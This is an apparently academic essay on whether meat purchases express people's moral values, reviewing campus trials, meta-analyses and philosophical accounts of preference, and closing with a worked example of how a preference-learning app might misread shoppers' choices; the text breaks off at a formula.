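In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) report an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the students read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video with factory farm footage. The other students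 read and discussed an article about giving to charity.

Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had earlier found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often as the others did.

They obtained receipts for 13,642 campus purchases by 495 of the students and focused on those of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) repeated the study with 730 students in three courses. This time the comparison group was 226 students who weren't taking any of the courses. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat.

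| Group | $4.99 or more: before | After | All purchases: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, meat ethics | 51.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| First trial, charity | 51.6% | 51.9% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Second trial, meat ethics | 50.7% | 41.8% | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| Second trial, comparison | 52.0% | 53.0% | 30.7% | 30.4% |

In both trials, students bought less meat after the class, while the comparison groups barely changed. The first trial's effect showed no sign of fading in the weeks the receipts covered. The pandemic prevented a longer follow-up of the second trial.

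Each trial has weaknesses that the other partly makes up for. In the first, the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic. In the second, most were not vegetarian, and meat purchases fell about as much among their students as among the vegetarians' students. But the second trial had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, and it did not randomly assign students to the class or the comparison group.

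The receipts also cover only some campus restaurants, so a student who skipped the chicken sandwich at lunch could have eaten a burger in town that evening. As another test, the first trial gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. Only 10% of the students who used it bought a vegetarian or vegan item, regardless of which class they had taken. But students used only 373 vouchers, so the test could have missed a difference of about six percentage points between the classes.

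Few students gave up meat altogether. In the first trial, only one student clearly went from buying meat to buying none, and the researchers conclude that many students cut down moderately. The averages could also result from a minority cutting down a lot. For example, if one student in four halved their meat purchases and nobody else changed, meat's share would fall from 52% to 45.5%.

### Whether the class worked by changing opinions

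The class also raised the share of students who agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, from 37% to 54% in the second trial. After the class, students who agreed bought meat in 35% of their purchases of at least $4.99, compared with 50% for students who didn't.

By a rough estimate, the change in stated opinion accounts for less than a third of the fall in meat's share of purchases. If each student who adopted the view had also started buying as those who held it did, 17% of students would have cut meat's share of their purchases by 15 points. The average would have fallen by 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points, but it actually fell by 8.9 points.

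Part of the gap could arise because the question is crude and counts "slightly agree" as agreement. The class may also have prompted students who already thought meat eating was wrong to act on that view, for example by deciding to take the vegetarian dish the next day. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also suggest that ham could have become less appealing to some students without a change in their beliefs.

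Other students probably had an influence too. At the end of each discussion in the second trial, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The rate ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

Half of the discussion groups in the second trial watched the factory farm video in class. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases in those groups and from 30% to 25% in the others. That difference could be due to chance, and the video had no detectable effect on students' opinions or on how guilty they thought they should feel.

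### A lecture on climate and health

*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) reports an experiment with 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles. The researchers randomly chose some economics classes to hear a 50-minute talk, with about 25 minutes on meat's contribution to climate change and 20 on health. The talk ended by encouraging students to eat less meat, and the students received a list of plant-based meals in the college's dining halls. The other classes heard a talk about economic inequality.

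Over three years and 103,375 meals, the chance that a meal contained meat fell by 5.6 percentage points compared with the other classes, while the chance of a vegetarian main course rose by 4.1 points. The rest of the shift was presumably to the salad bar, where some salads contained meat, so the true fall may be slightly smaller.

The effect lasted through the third year, but there is little evidence that it grew. It was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third, but the group changed over that time as older students, who seem to have responded less, graduated. Among the 145 students who were there throughout, the effect varied only between 7.5 and 9.7 points.

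Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that meat purchases in this trial had slowly returned to about their earlier level by the end of the first year. But according to the original paper's abstract, reproduced in The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, the effect weakened after the first semester but remained statistically significant all year. The longer record supports the abstract's account. However, the researchers assigned only about ten whole classes, and students who heard the talk had eaten less meat even before it (59% of meals compared with 66%). The analysis subtracts that difference, but with so few classes, other differences between them could still matter.

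The talk stressed that beef is worse for the climate than poultry or fish. Relative to how often students in the study chose each, beef fell by about 11% and poultry and fish by about 9%. Beef should have fallen much more than other meat if students had followed the argument closely, so they may have taken away the simpler message that they should eat less meat.

For some students, climate is a moral reason to eat less meat because their meals affect other people, while health is mostly a matter of self-interest. The trial can't separate the effects of these two reasons, and the talk included no argument about the treatment of animals. Only the Riverside trials tested such an argument directly.

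### The average across many trials

Most appeals to eat less meat do worse than these. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025), the meta-analysis described earlier, found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, almost two thirds smaller than when it included weaker studies.

If meat intake varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 grams a day, as in the earlier example, the average intervention's effect of 0.07 standard deviations would cut about 4 grams from a daily intake of roughly 130. The college trials had slightly larger effects. A yes-or-no outcome that happens 60% of the time has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so the fall of 5.6 percentage points at Occidental is about 0.11 standard deviations. The effect in the first Riverside trial was about 0.13 for larger purchases.

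Green and colleagues also give separate averages for different reasons:

| Reason offered | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Environment | 0.09 |
| Health | 0.08 |
| Animal welfare | 0.03 |

These figures suggest that arguments about animals have the least effect, but many trials combined several reasons, and trials rarely differed only in the argument they used. The appeals were often leaflets, articles or videos. The Riverside class lasted longer, and students had to read the argument and discuss it with each other, which may explain why an argument about animals had more effect there.

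Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had a larger average effect, 0.25. Their participants may have switched to chicken or fish, which would help with some of the health concerns but usually mean killing more animals.

The average could be lower than 0.07. After a correction for publication bias, it was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction may go too far, since null results do get published in this field. On the other hand, many trials relied on people's own reports of what they ate, and people who have just read a leaflet about pig farms may want to say they ate less pork.

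Reviewers have also criticised the methods. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the researchers left out small studies unnecessarily, handled missing data badly and guessed at many effect sizes. When a paper reported only that an intervention had no effect, Green and colleagues entered it as 0.01. That seems reasonable for one study, but it would pull the average down if some of those papers had found small effects that weren't statistically significant. *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (The Unjournal, 2025) calls the statistical analysis strong but faults the literature search. The average effect is therefore uncertain, although a large one would be hard to reconcile with these trials.

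### Labels in German cafeterias

A label at the counter costs less than a class and reaches people as they choose their food. Researchers in Hamburg and Kiel studied climate, health and animal welfare labels in university dining halls and found that the labels didn't have the desired effect, according to the University of Hamburg's *Labels Do Not Lead to More Sustainable Consumption in University Cafeterias* (2026). The study's title refers to "limited and unintended effects".

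The carbon label in Macdonald's experiment seemed to shift some students' choices, but those choices were hypothetical. Diners in a cafeteria may be hungry or in a queue, and may not read the label.

The German result is only weak evidence that diners don't care about animals, the climate or their health. A label gives a fact or a rating without an argument, and a diner who already knows that beef is bad for the climate learns nothing new from it. But the result does suggest that reminding people of a concern they already have isn't enough to change many lunch choices.

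### How eating meat becomes a moral matter

Someone can agree that factory farming is cruel and still see what they eat as a matter of taste. When something that was morally neutral to a person becomes a question of right and wrong, psychologists call the change moralisation.

In three studies published in 2019 as *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues examined how people come to see eating meat as a moral issue. The first tracked students through a semester-long university course that highlighted the suffering of animals raised for meat. In the other two, participants watched a short series of emotionally powerful videos. The researchers measured beliefs and feelings several times to see who came to hold this view and how they had differed from the other participants.

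The main predictors of the change were feeling moral emotions, such as guilt or disgust, when thinking about meat, and connecting meat to a principle the person already held, which the researchers call moral piggybacking. For instance, a woman who has always believed it is wrong to cause needless suffering might realise that this principle covers chickens. People who saw being moral as central to who they are were also more likely to change.

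These are predictors, so they have the same limits as the survey results on habit and attitudes. Guilt may lead someone to see meat as a moral issue, or it may be a sign that she already does. Still, the findings could explain why opinions and purchases are so loosely linked at Riverside. A student who ticks "slightly agree" after reading Rachels has accepted a claim but may feel nothing when she sees a chicken sandwich.

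### Mixed feelings on a computer screen

Psychologists call it ambivalence when a person has positive and negative feelings about the same thing. People may not notice the conflict or may want to appear decisive, so instead of asking about it directly, some researchers record how people move a computer mouse. The participant clicks at the bottom of the screen, sees a picture of a dish, and moves the pointer to "good" in one top corner or "bad" in the other. The researchers measure how far the pointer strays from a straight line. Someone with no doubts tends to move almost straight to her answer, while someone drawn to the other answer tends to bend towards it on the way.

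Benjamin Buttlar and Eva Walther used this method in a 2018 study, *Measuring the Meat Paradox*, and found signs that people who eat meat are ambivalent about it. They also linked ambivalence to moral disengagement, the ways people justify an act to themselves so that it no longer troubles them.

A curved path can't show what the conflict is about. A man who hesitates over a picture of steak might be thinking of the cow or of his cholesterol. The path also can't show how strong each side of the conflict is when he orders, since a person can hesitate for a fraction of a second over every steak and still order one each time. The method is useful mainly as evidence against the idea that meat eaters have no reservations at all.

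### Weak concern, blocked concern or a committed minority

Three things could explain the small effects of moral reasons. Most people may care little about animals when they choose food. They may care a good deal but find that habit, taste, price or convenience gets in the way. Or a minority may care strongly enough to act, but be too few to change the average much.

Price and convenience were not much of an obstacle in the college trials. At Occidental, every food station offered at least one vegetarian main course. At Riverside, grilled cheese and hummus sandwiches cost between $2.99 and $3.49, less than many meat dishes. After an hour of argument, students still bought most of the meat they otherwise would have, so if something kept them from acting on their concern, it was probably taste or habit.

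People cut down more when they get practical help as well as reasons. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* reports a trial with 115 volunteers who regularly ate meat. Half received free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes, success stories and information about the benefits of eating less meat. After four weeks, they ate 63 grams less meat a day than the control group, a difference equal to about half of what they had eaten before. Four weeks after the free products stopped, the difference was 39 grams.

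Making the alternative free and easier to cook had a large effect on people who also had reasons to change, which fits the idea that price and inconvenience had stopped them from acting on their concern. But free food may also appeal to people with no such concern, and volunteers for a study on eating less meat are probably keener than most to cut down. The difference shrank after the free products stopped, which suggests that price or convenience mattered. The part that lasted could have come from new recipes as easily as from the information.

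Good intentions alone seem to have a less lasting effect. In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to cut down ate less meat than a control group during the month. Three months later, both groups had cut down by the same amount.

The minority explanation is right about the few people who eat no meat, whose attitudes to animals clearly differ from other people's. It is harder to confirm for people who change during a trial. At Occidental, some students who heard the talk changed a great deal, more changed moderately, and some didn't change at all, a pattern between a uniform small shift and a few dramatic conversions.

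On balance, the evidence best fits the view that most meat eaters have only weak moral concern about eating meat, and that the small group with strong concern mostly eats no meat already. Some people in between, such as the Riverside students who called factory-farmed meat unethical but still bought meat in about a third of their larger purchases, probably care but are held back by habit, taste, price or convenience. A trial could estimate how many people are held back this way by giving some participants free meat substitutes, some a moral argument, some both and some neither. If these drivers are blocking real concern, the argument should have a much larger effect on people who also get the substitutes than on those who don't.

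## Whether such choices express values

A Riverside student who called factory-farmed meat unethical might buy a chicken sandwich a week later. She may value the sandwich more than her answer suggested, or she may have bought something she doesn't value. Economists and philosophers disagree about cases like hers, largely because they disagree about what valuing is.

### What the buyer gave up

Suppose a student agrees on a questionnaire that factory farming is wrong, then buys a $6 chicken sandwich instead of a $3.49 hummus one. An economist who infers preferences from choices would treat the purchase as better evidence of her preferences than her answer. To buy the chicken, she gave up the hummus sandwich and another $2.51, which she could have spent on anything, including a donation to an animal charity. She gave up nothing by agreeing with the statement. By relying on the purchase, the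 economist also avoids having to judge which of her wishes are worthy.

She may still care about chickens, but not enough to give up the flavour at that price, as with the supermarket chicken in the section on price.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has a more demanding account of preference, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. On his definition, the student prefers the chicken if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks relevant to how much she values the two sandwiches. This makes a preference closer to a judgment than to a feeling. Her ranking already takes into account her concern for the animals, the flavour and the price, so it makes no sense to say that she preferred the chicken but valued the hummus more.

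Hausman distinguishes preference from choice, though. If the student wrongly believed that the hummus sandwiches had sold out, she might buy the chicken while preferring hummus. He also accepts that people can rank options carelessly, and lists flaws such as inertia, inattention and addiction that make their preferences a poor guide to their welfare. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner objects that economists don't use Hausman's concept of preference and don't need an explicit definition at all. If Angner is right, an economist can predict the student's lunches without knowing whether she thinks chicken is better, and a "preference" in a study of meat sales is little evidence of values.

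### Wanting without valuing

A smoker spends money on cigarettes and may still wish she didn't want them. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that wanting something and valuing it are different. "What she most wants" can mean what she desires most strongly or what she thinks most worth having. If we measure the strength of her desires by what she does, her strongest desire will always be for the thing she chose, but that tells us nothing about what she thinks worth having.

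Sometimes a person wants something she sees no value in. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good. More often, people value what they want, but they want it more strongly than they value it. The student may think a tasty lunch is good but sparing the chicken is better, and still buy the chicken.

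On Watson's account, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a complete plan of this kind. He adds that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value in the appropriate circumstances, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it. This condition requires only an inclination, so a student who hesitates over the hummus might meet it. One who has eaten meat every day for years without any reluctance probably doesn't, even if she reports the value on a survey.

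In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen similarly objects to treating choices as a complete record of what people care about, and he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, quotes his example of someone who learns that other people are being tortured. Her concern is sympathy if the knowledge makes her sick, and commitment if she feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. Likewise, one shopper might leave the chicken on the shelf because the thought of the farm would spoil her dinner, while another would enjoy it but thinks buying it is wrong, and their receipts would not show the difference.

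Sen therefore thinks that a single ranking of options can't represent both a person's choices and her moral judgments, and he proposes that people also rank the rankings. In the blog post's example, someone who ranks lamb above lentils but thinks the reverse ranking would be better could say "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". Hausman would instead put her commitments into one overall ranking. That may be enough to predict what she eats, but it doesn't distinguish a person who likes lamb from a person who likes lamb and wishes she didn't.

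Watson objects to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that a person identifies with one of her desires by wanting it to move her. His objection applies to any view that gives special weight to desires about one's own desires. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, he argues, so it isn't clear why it should represent her better than her other desires do. Someone might wish she liked lentils only because her friends do. For Watson, what matters is whether she judges eating lentils to be more worthwhile.

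Another approach keeps choices as evidence but discards some of them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank one option as better for a person than another, roughly, if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Their earlier paper, *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, introduces "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how we judge its results. A dish's position on the counter would be an example. They also suggest setting aside choices a person made when she couldn't attend properly, process the information or do what she wanted.

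The shopper who bought chicken on 45 trips out of 50 shows how much depends on that last step. If she bought the available meat-free pieces on the other five trips, the rule ranks neither product above the other, because she sometimes chose each. If we discard the 45 trips because she was tired and went by habit, the meat-free pieces rank first, based on five purchases. If we instead discard the five because she had just watched an upsetting film and wasn't thinking clearly, chicken ranks first. Somebody has to decide which state of mind impaired her. The rule is also about welfare, and a choice we exclude could still express something she cares about.

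### Pleasure, thrift and ease as values

Both Watson and Sen leave room for a simpler reply: enjoying dinner is a value too. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists ten basic values, including hedonism, meaning pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself, and universalism, which includes protecting nature. He holds that people share these values but differ in how much importance they give each one, and that most acts serve some values at the expense of others. On this view, the student's sandwich expressed her values, pleasure more than concern for animals, and an observer who sees no value in it is considering only moral values.

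*Food Values* (Lusk and Briggeman, 2009) applies a similar idea to shopping. The researchers listed eleven food values, including taste, price and convenience, and measured their importance with best-worst scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from a set. Safety, nutrition, taste and price were among the most important on average, while fairness, tradition and origin were among the least. People's food values differed a great deal, and were related both to whether they said they would buy organic food and to whether they actually bought it.

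That last finding suggests that the rankings reflect more than what people say. But "value" here means something that matters to a person when choosing food, and a shopper can give price a lot of weight because she is short of money, without thinking that cheapness makes for a good life. In Schwartz's theory, values are principles that guide people's lives. His list includes pleasure but has no separate entry for thrift or ease.

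A shopper who values pleasure doesn't necessarily value meat, since a mushroom pie or a good film can also give pleasure. Similarly, a person who valued an easy lunch could get one at Radboud University both before and after the cafeteria put its meat out of sight. So the strongest version of this view implies that most meat purchases express values, but ones that other food could satisfy if it were as good, as cheap and as easy to get.

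### No settled preference underneath

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt an assumption that many of these accounts share, that a settled preference lies beneath the behaviour. In one experiment they describe, students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while other students, who had already received the mug, were asked what they would sell it for. The median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Both groups could leave with the same things, so such a large difference is hard to defend, but that doesn't tell us which figure is wrong.

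Infante and colleagues mainly criticise "preference purification", the attempt to work out what people would choose without errors of reasoning. They think it assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but neither logic nor economics determines how he should weigh the two. If his reasoning doesn't settle the matter and he feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, he can take it without making an error of reasoning. So Joe's preference might still depend on the display even if all his errors were removed.

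In the Radboud canteen trial, customers bought nearly as many meat items as vegetarian ones before the display changed, and hardly any meat ten weeks later. For many of them, there may be no fact about which purchases showed what they really wanted.

The argument has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. And SuperReasoner can't decide only because they assume that his reasons leave the question open. A shopper convinced that killing animals for food is wrong has a reason that settles it. A person can also have firm values that don't rank two particular lunches, just as a devoted parent may have no view on which of two parks to take her children to.

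Hausman disputed the criticism, and the three economists answered him in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification in another way, by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. We can then ask what a person's attitudes would be if they were coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. But we can't learn what the student values from coherence alone. She thinks buying factory-farmed chicken is wrong, knows that this chicken is factory-farmed, and intends to buy it. She could make her attitudes fit together better by putting the sandwich back or by deciding that factory farming isn't so bad, and the jerky experiment suggests that people tend to do the second.

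### Habits and the reasons that began them

A shopper may express her values even when she reaches for the usual pack of chicken without thinking. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that people can't deliberate before everything they do, because deliberating is itself something they do, and they would first have to deliberate about that. A driver who brakes for a child in the road acts for an excellent reason without considering it. Another philosopher, Bill Pollard, treats habitual acts as a person's own as long as she can step in and stop them. By that standard the shopper's purchase is her own, since she can put the chicken back.

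A better test is whether the original reason for the habit still holds. If she started buying chicken because her children would eat it, then while they live at home the habit saves her from making a decision she would make anyway. After they leave, she may keep buying it out of habit even though that reason is gone. Watson describes a similar case, in which a person raised to think that divorce is always wrong still recoils from it although she sees no justification for staying married. Watson denies that she values staying married. Food habits can probably outlast their reasons too, since people with strong habits in the popcorn experiment seemed to keep eating popcorn they disliked.

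The same standard has to apply to people who avoid meat. A woman who has cooked lentils instead of meat for twenty years may no longer think about animals when she cooks. Her cooking still seems to express her concern for them, because that concern led her to form the habit and she would presumably resume it if moving house broke her routine.

Many meat eaters never had a reason of their own for eating meat, because they learned to eat it at their parents' table. They can still make the habit their own by thinking about it and approving of it. Until they do, it shows more about their upbringing than about their values.

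Habits can also express character through what a person leaves unchanged. A shopper who reads a disturbing article about chicken farms and buys her usual pack that Thursday may not have connected the two. If she has thought about the article several times and is still buying the same pack two years later, inattention explains less of her behavior.

### Pleasure the eater stands behind

On Watson's account, taste can reflect what a person values, although some writers treat it as an appetite that acts on people from outside their judgment. Hunger arises whatever a person thinks is good, but she may value eating because she enjoys it, and she enjoys it only because she gets hungry. Watson asks us to imagine getting all our nourishment from tasteless capsules and never feeling hungry. Most of us would think we had lost something worth having. People who feel that way value the pleasure of roast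 chicken for more than relief from hunger.

Meat eaters who like the taste equally well may differ in whether they would take a harmless pill that permanently removed their liking for meat but left them enjoying everything else. Someone who would refuse because Sunday lunch would be less enjoyable values the pleasure of eating meat. Someone who would gladly take it wants meat but doesn't value wanting it, like a person who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. Many people would probably refuse because they distrust pills, so the question works better as a thought experiment than as a survey item.

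Someone can value the pleasure of eating meat without thinking that it justifies buying it. Watson contrasts a celibate who thinks sex is good but gives it up with a man who regards his sexual desires as the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining. Vegetarians can differ in the same way. One misses bacon but thinks the animals matter more, while another finds her old craving for it repellent. If the first gives in and eats bacon at a hotel breakfast, her choice expresses something she values, though she values the animals more.

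I would therefore count most purchases for taste as expressing a value, because most people are happy to defend enjoying their food. But this doesn't mean they have judged that their enjoyment matters more than the animal, since many have never considered the two together.

### A tight budget and thrift

Price leads two shoppers to choose a £4 pack of chicken over a £6 pack from a farm with better welfare. One has £25 a week for food, so the extra £2 would be 8% of her budget. The other has £250 a week, so it would be 0.8% of hers, but she hates paying more than she has to.

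Only the second shopper expresses thrift. The first may dislike having to economise and would buy the better chicken if she could. Her choice shows that she wanted the £2 for other things, and if those were her son's bus fares, it expresses care for him. It doesn't show that she values cheapness or cares little about chickens. Revealed-preference economists would mostly agree, because they separate what a person prefers from what she can afford, and her purchase shows only that she preferred the £4 pack to other things she could afford.

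The obvious way to distinguish two shoppers who buy the same chicken for different reasons is to give both £30 more a week and see whether either switches to a different chicken. This test could still mislead, because the poorer shopper might reasonably spend the money on heating first. People usually buy more meat as their incomes rise, so a tight budget more often keeps them from eating as much meat as they want than pushes them towards it. Tight budgets that affect which meat people buy usually push them towards cheaper kinds.

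### What not bothering shows

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has argued that how much a person cares shows in what she notices, what she feels and how easily she is put off, as well as in what she believes. If so, we can learn about people's values from how much convenience affects their choices. A shopper who says she minds about chickens, but won't walk one aisle further for meat-free pieces she also likes, doesn't seem to mind much. Similarly, the Radboud customers who stopped eating meat when they had to ask for it didn't want meat much. Their change gives little reason to think they were concerned about animals.

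Failing to seek out an alternative is stronger evidence of weak concern when doing so would take less effort. Walking an extra aisle is easy for most people on a free Saturday but may be too much for a nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift. A shopper may also not know that the alternative exists, or may skip it because she thinks one purchase makes no difference, however much she cares. Her other habits can help show whether effort is the obstacle. If she regularly crosses town for a particular coffee, fatigue is a poor explanation for skipping the aisle.

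People's values are harder to infer from meat they eat by default. A guest who eats the beef her friend has cooked didn't choose it, and refusing it would be rude. Eating it expresses good manners, which many people value, but it is very weak evidence of what she thinks about cattle.

Arpaly's work also challenges Watson's view. She discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but finds that he can't. Arpaly credits him with responding to Jim's humanity even though his considered judgment is that he is doing wrong. Similarly, someone might insist that animals don't matter yet keep finding reasons not to order the lamb. Her behavior may then be a better guide to what she cares about than anything she would defend in a cool moment.

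### Telling the eater what moved her

If a value is something a person would stand by on reflection, we could test whether her choice expresses one by telling her what caused it and asking whether she stands by it. A diner who learns that he took the curry because it came first on the counter might not care, or he might say that he had meant to have the vegetable stew. Someone who learns that she buys chicken because it is cheap may say that she already knew this and stands by her choice.

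A trial measures average effects, so it can't show why one person chose a particular lunch. At College A in Cambridge, 24% of meals were vegetarian when a quarter of the dishes were, and 39% when half were. If the change in the menu didn't push anyone towards meat, it caused about 15 of every 39 vegetarian meals on the second menu, and the other 24 would have been vegetarian anyway. A researcher who told all 39 diners that the menu had made them choose vegetarian food would be wrong about most of them and couldn't tell which ones.

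Meat eaters also defend their choices, readily calling meat natural and necessary. Mazar and Wood found that people credit their moods and wishes for acts that habit explained at least as well, and eaters who endorse eating meat may be explaining a habit in the same way. Watson adds that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgment, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while she wants it. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this might happen with food. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, although the delivery time was the same.

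Asking the same person before and after lunch would catch some of this. But if her answers differ, we still have to decide which to believe, and the answer she gave while hungry is not obviously the wrong one, since a person who has just eaten may underrate how good dinner will be. She may also have no settled answer, in which case the interview produces an endorsement rather than detecting one she already held.

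### Regret

Regret is useful evidence of values because people often feel it without a researcher's prompting and because it implies a standard that the person thinks she fell short of. UK adults trying to cut down on meat regretted nearly half of the meals at which they ate it, so it is hard to describe them as having done just what they valued most.

When people regret eating meat, it isn't always clear what they regret. A man may be sorry he ate a steak because it cost £30 or gave him heartburn. Guilt doesn't prove that someone holds a value either. On Watson's account, someone with a puritan upbringing can still feel the guilt she was trained to feel about pleasures she now judges perfectly good. A person who grew up among vegetarians might feel the same way about eating ham.

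Another problem is that regret comes after the meal, when the appetite has gone but the reasons against eating meat remain, so people give the pleasure too little weight. And people who regret the same thing every week for years without once trying to avoid it begin to fall short of Watson's own condition that a value must have some influence on what a person is inclined to do.

A lack of regret about eating meat is even weaker evidence of people's values, because they may endorse the choice, may never have thought about it, or may have learned not to think about it.

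### Taking the driver away

A researcher can remove a driver and see whether people still choose meat, rather than asking them. If a shopper stops buying chicken when the store moves it, she was buying it because of where it was. If she looks for it in the new aisle, she wants it for some other reason.

This is the best of the tests for finding causes, but a cause can also be a value. If a manufacturer made chicken taste of cardboard and everyone stopped buying it, the result would show that taste had driven their purchases. It would leave open whether they valued the pleasure, because we would expect people who value good food to stop buying it too. The table gives the corresponding problem for each driver.

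| Driver | How to remove it | Why a change in purchases may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Move the product or change the shop | The extra walk also makes chicken less convenient |
| Taste | Offer a meat-free product that people like equally well | People who value pleasure should be willing to switch |
| Price | Make the options cost the same | Thrifty shoppers and poor ones may both switch |
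| Convenience | Make the options equally easy to get | A new layout brings its own default |

Removal works best for habit and position, because hardly anyone would say they value a product's place on the shelf. It works badly for taste, both for the reason above and because the studies that tried to make meat and its substitutes equal never showed that people liked the two equally well. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges and whose approach Infante and colleagues criticise, give a reason for caution about layouts. A cafeteria has to display its food somehow, and if customers' choices depend on the display, they have no firm preferences beforehand for any arrangement to reveal.

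If people keep buying meat after it becomes less convenient, that doesn't prove the choice expresses a value either. A shopper who looks for chicken after the store moves it to another aisle may do so because she has learned to like it over twenty years of eating it, or because she knows no other recipe.

The tests would be more useful if run together on the same people. A supermarket could move its chicken for two months and use loyalty cards to record who stopped buying it. Researchers could then ask those shoppers whether they missed it, tell them what the store had done, and ask whether they wanted the old layout back. A shopper who didn't miss the chicken and doesn't mind what the store did was buying it mostly out of habit. One who is annoyed and returns to her usual pack the next week probably wanted the chicken and stands by that preference. A third might be relieved, and say she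 had been meaning to stop for years. Her earlier purchases would be poor evidence of what she values, even though she had paid for chicken dozens of times.

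## What a preference learner should infer from such choices

A supermarket that moved its chicken and then interviewed its customers could learn a good deal about what each of them values, but a grocery app that suggests next week's dinners usually has only their receipts. Its designers can turn those receipts into scores in roughly four ways. They can count every purchase at face value, treat the effects of habit, taste, price and convenience as random noise, discard the purchases that these drivers influenced, or estimate how much each driver adds to a score and decide later which drivers reflect something the shopper cares about.

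These policies are easiest to compare on an invented shopper whose true scores we know. On each trip she buys either chicken or meat-free pieces, which cost the same.

| Influence | Points added to chicken's lead |
|---|---|
| Taste | +1.5 |
| Habit | +1.0 |
| Convenience | +0.5 |
| Concern about animals | −1.0 |
| Total | +2.0 |

With b = 1, the choice formula puts her chance of buying chicken at exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or 88%, so she buys it on about 44 trips out of 50.

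### Taking purchases at face value

An app that counts purchases will correctly give chicken a lead of 2.0 points. It will also predict what she buys on her next trip as well as any program could, as long as nothing in the shop changes.

The designers would go wrong if they used the 2.0 to infer how she feels about animals while recording only whether a product comes from one. That feature would then have to account for all 2.0 points. The app would conclude that she likes a product more for coming from an animal, as if she disliked animals, when in fact she marks it down by 1.0. If the app had to pick a jacket for her, it would favour leather over an imitation that looked, felt and cost the same, though she would choose the imitation 73% of the time.

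The app can also wrongly attribute the effect of its own ranking to her preferences. If it lists chicken first because she usually buys it, and that makes chicken easier to choose by another 0.5 points, her chicken purchases rise to 92% of the total. The app then raises its estimate to 2.5, although she likes chicken no more than before.

A learner that pools many shoppers' choices can also infer a preference that none of them has. Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons use the choice formula with two options, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference. Suppose half of an app's customers prefer chicken by 4 points and the other half prefer the meat-free pieces by 1. Together they buy chicken about 63% of the time, which implies a lead of 0.5 points for chicken.

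### Treating the drivers as noise

Designers who distrust the purchases might lower b, reasoning that a tired shopper acting out of habit doesn't choose very carefully. As the first section explained, using the same lower b for every trip can't reverse the inferred preference, and it increases the best-fitting lead.

Lowering b weakens the inferred preference only if the learner starts from an assumption about how large such leads usually are. Suppose it starts from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees 44 chicken purchases in 50 trips. With b = 1, its best estimate of the lead is 1.7. The estimate rises to 2.5 with b = 0.5, but falls to 0.9 with b = 0.05 and 0.2 with b = 0.01. At very low values of b, each purchase is such weak evidence that the estimate stays close to zero. But it never falls below zero, where the shopper's concern about animals lies.

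The guarantee against reversal disappears if b depends on which product she picked, as it does in the method that Horter and colleagues propose for chatbot training. They set b separately for each comparison:

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(t − D)))

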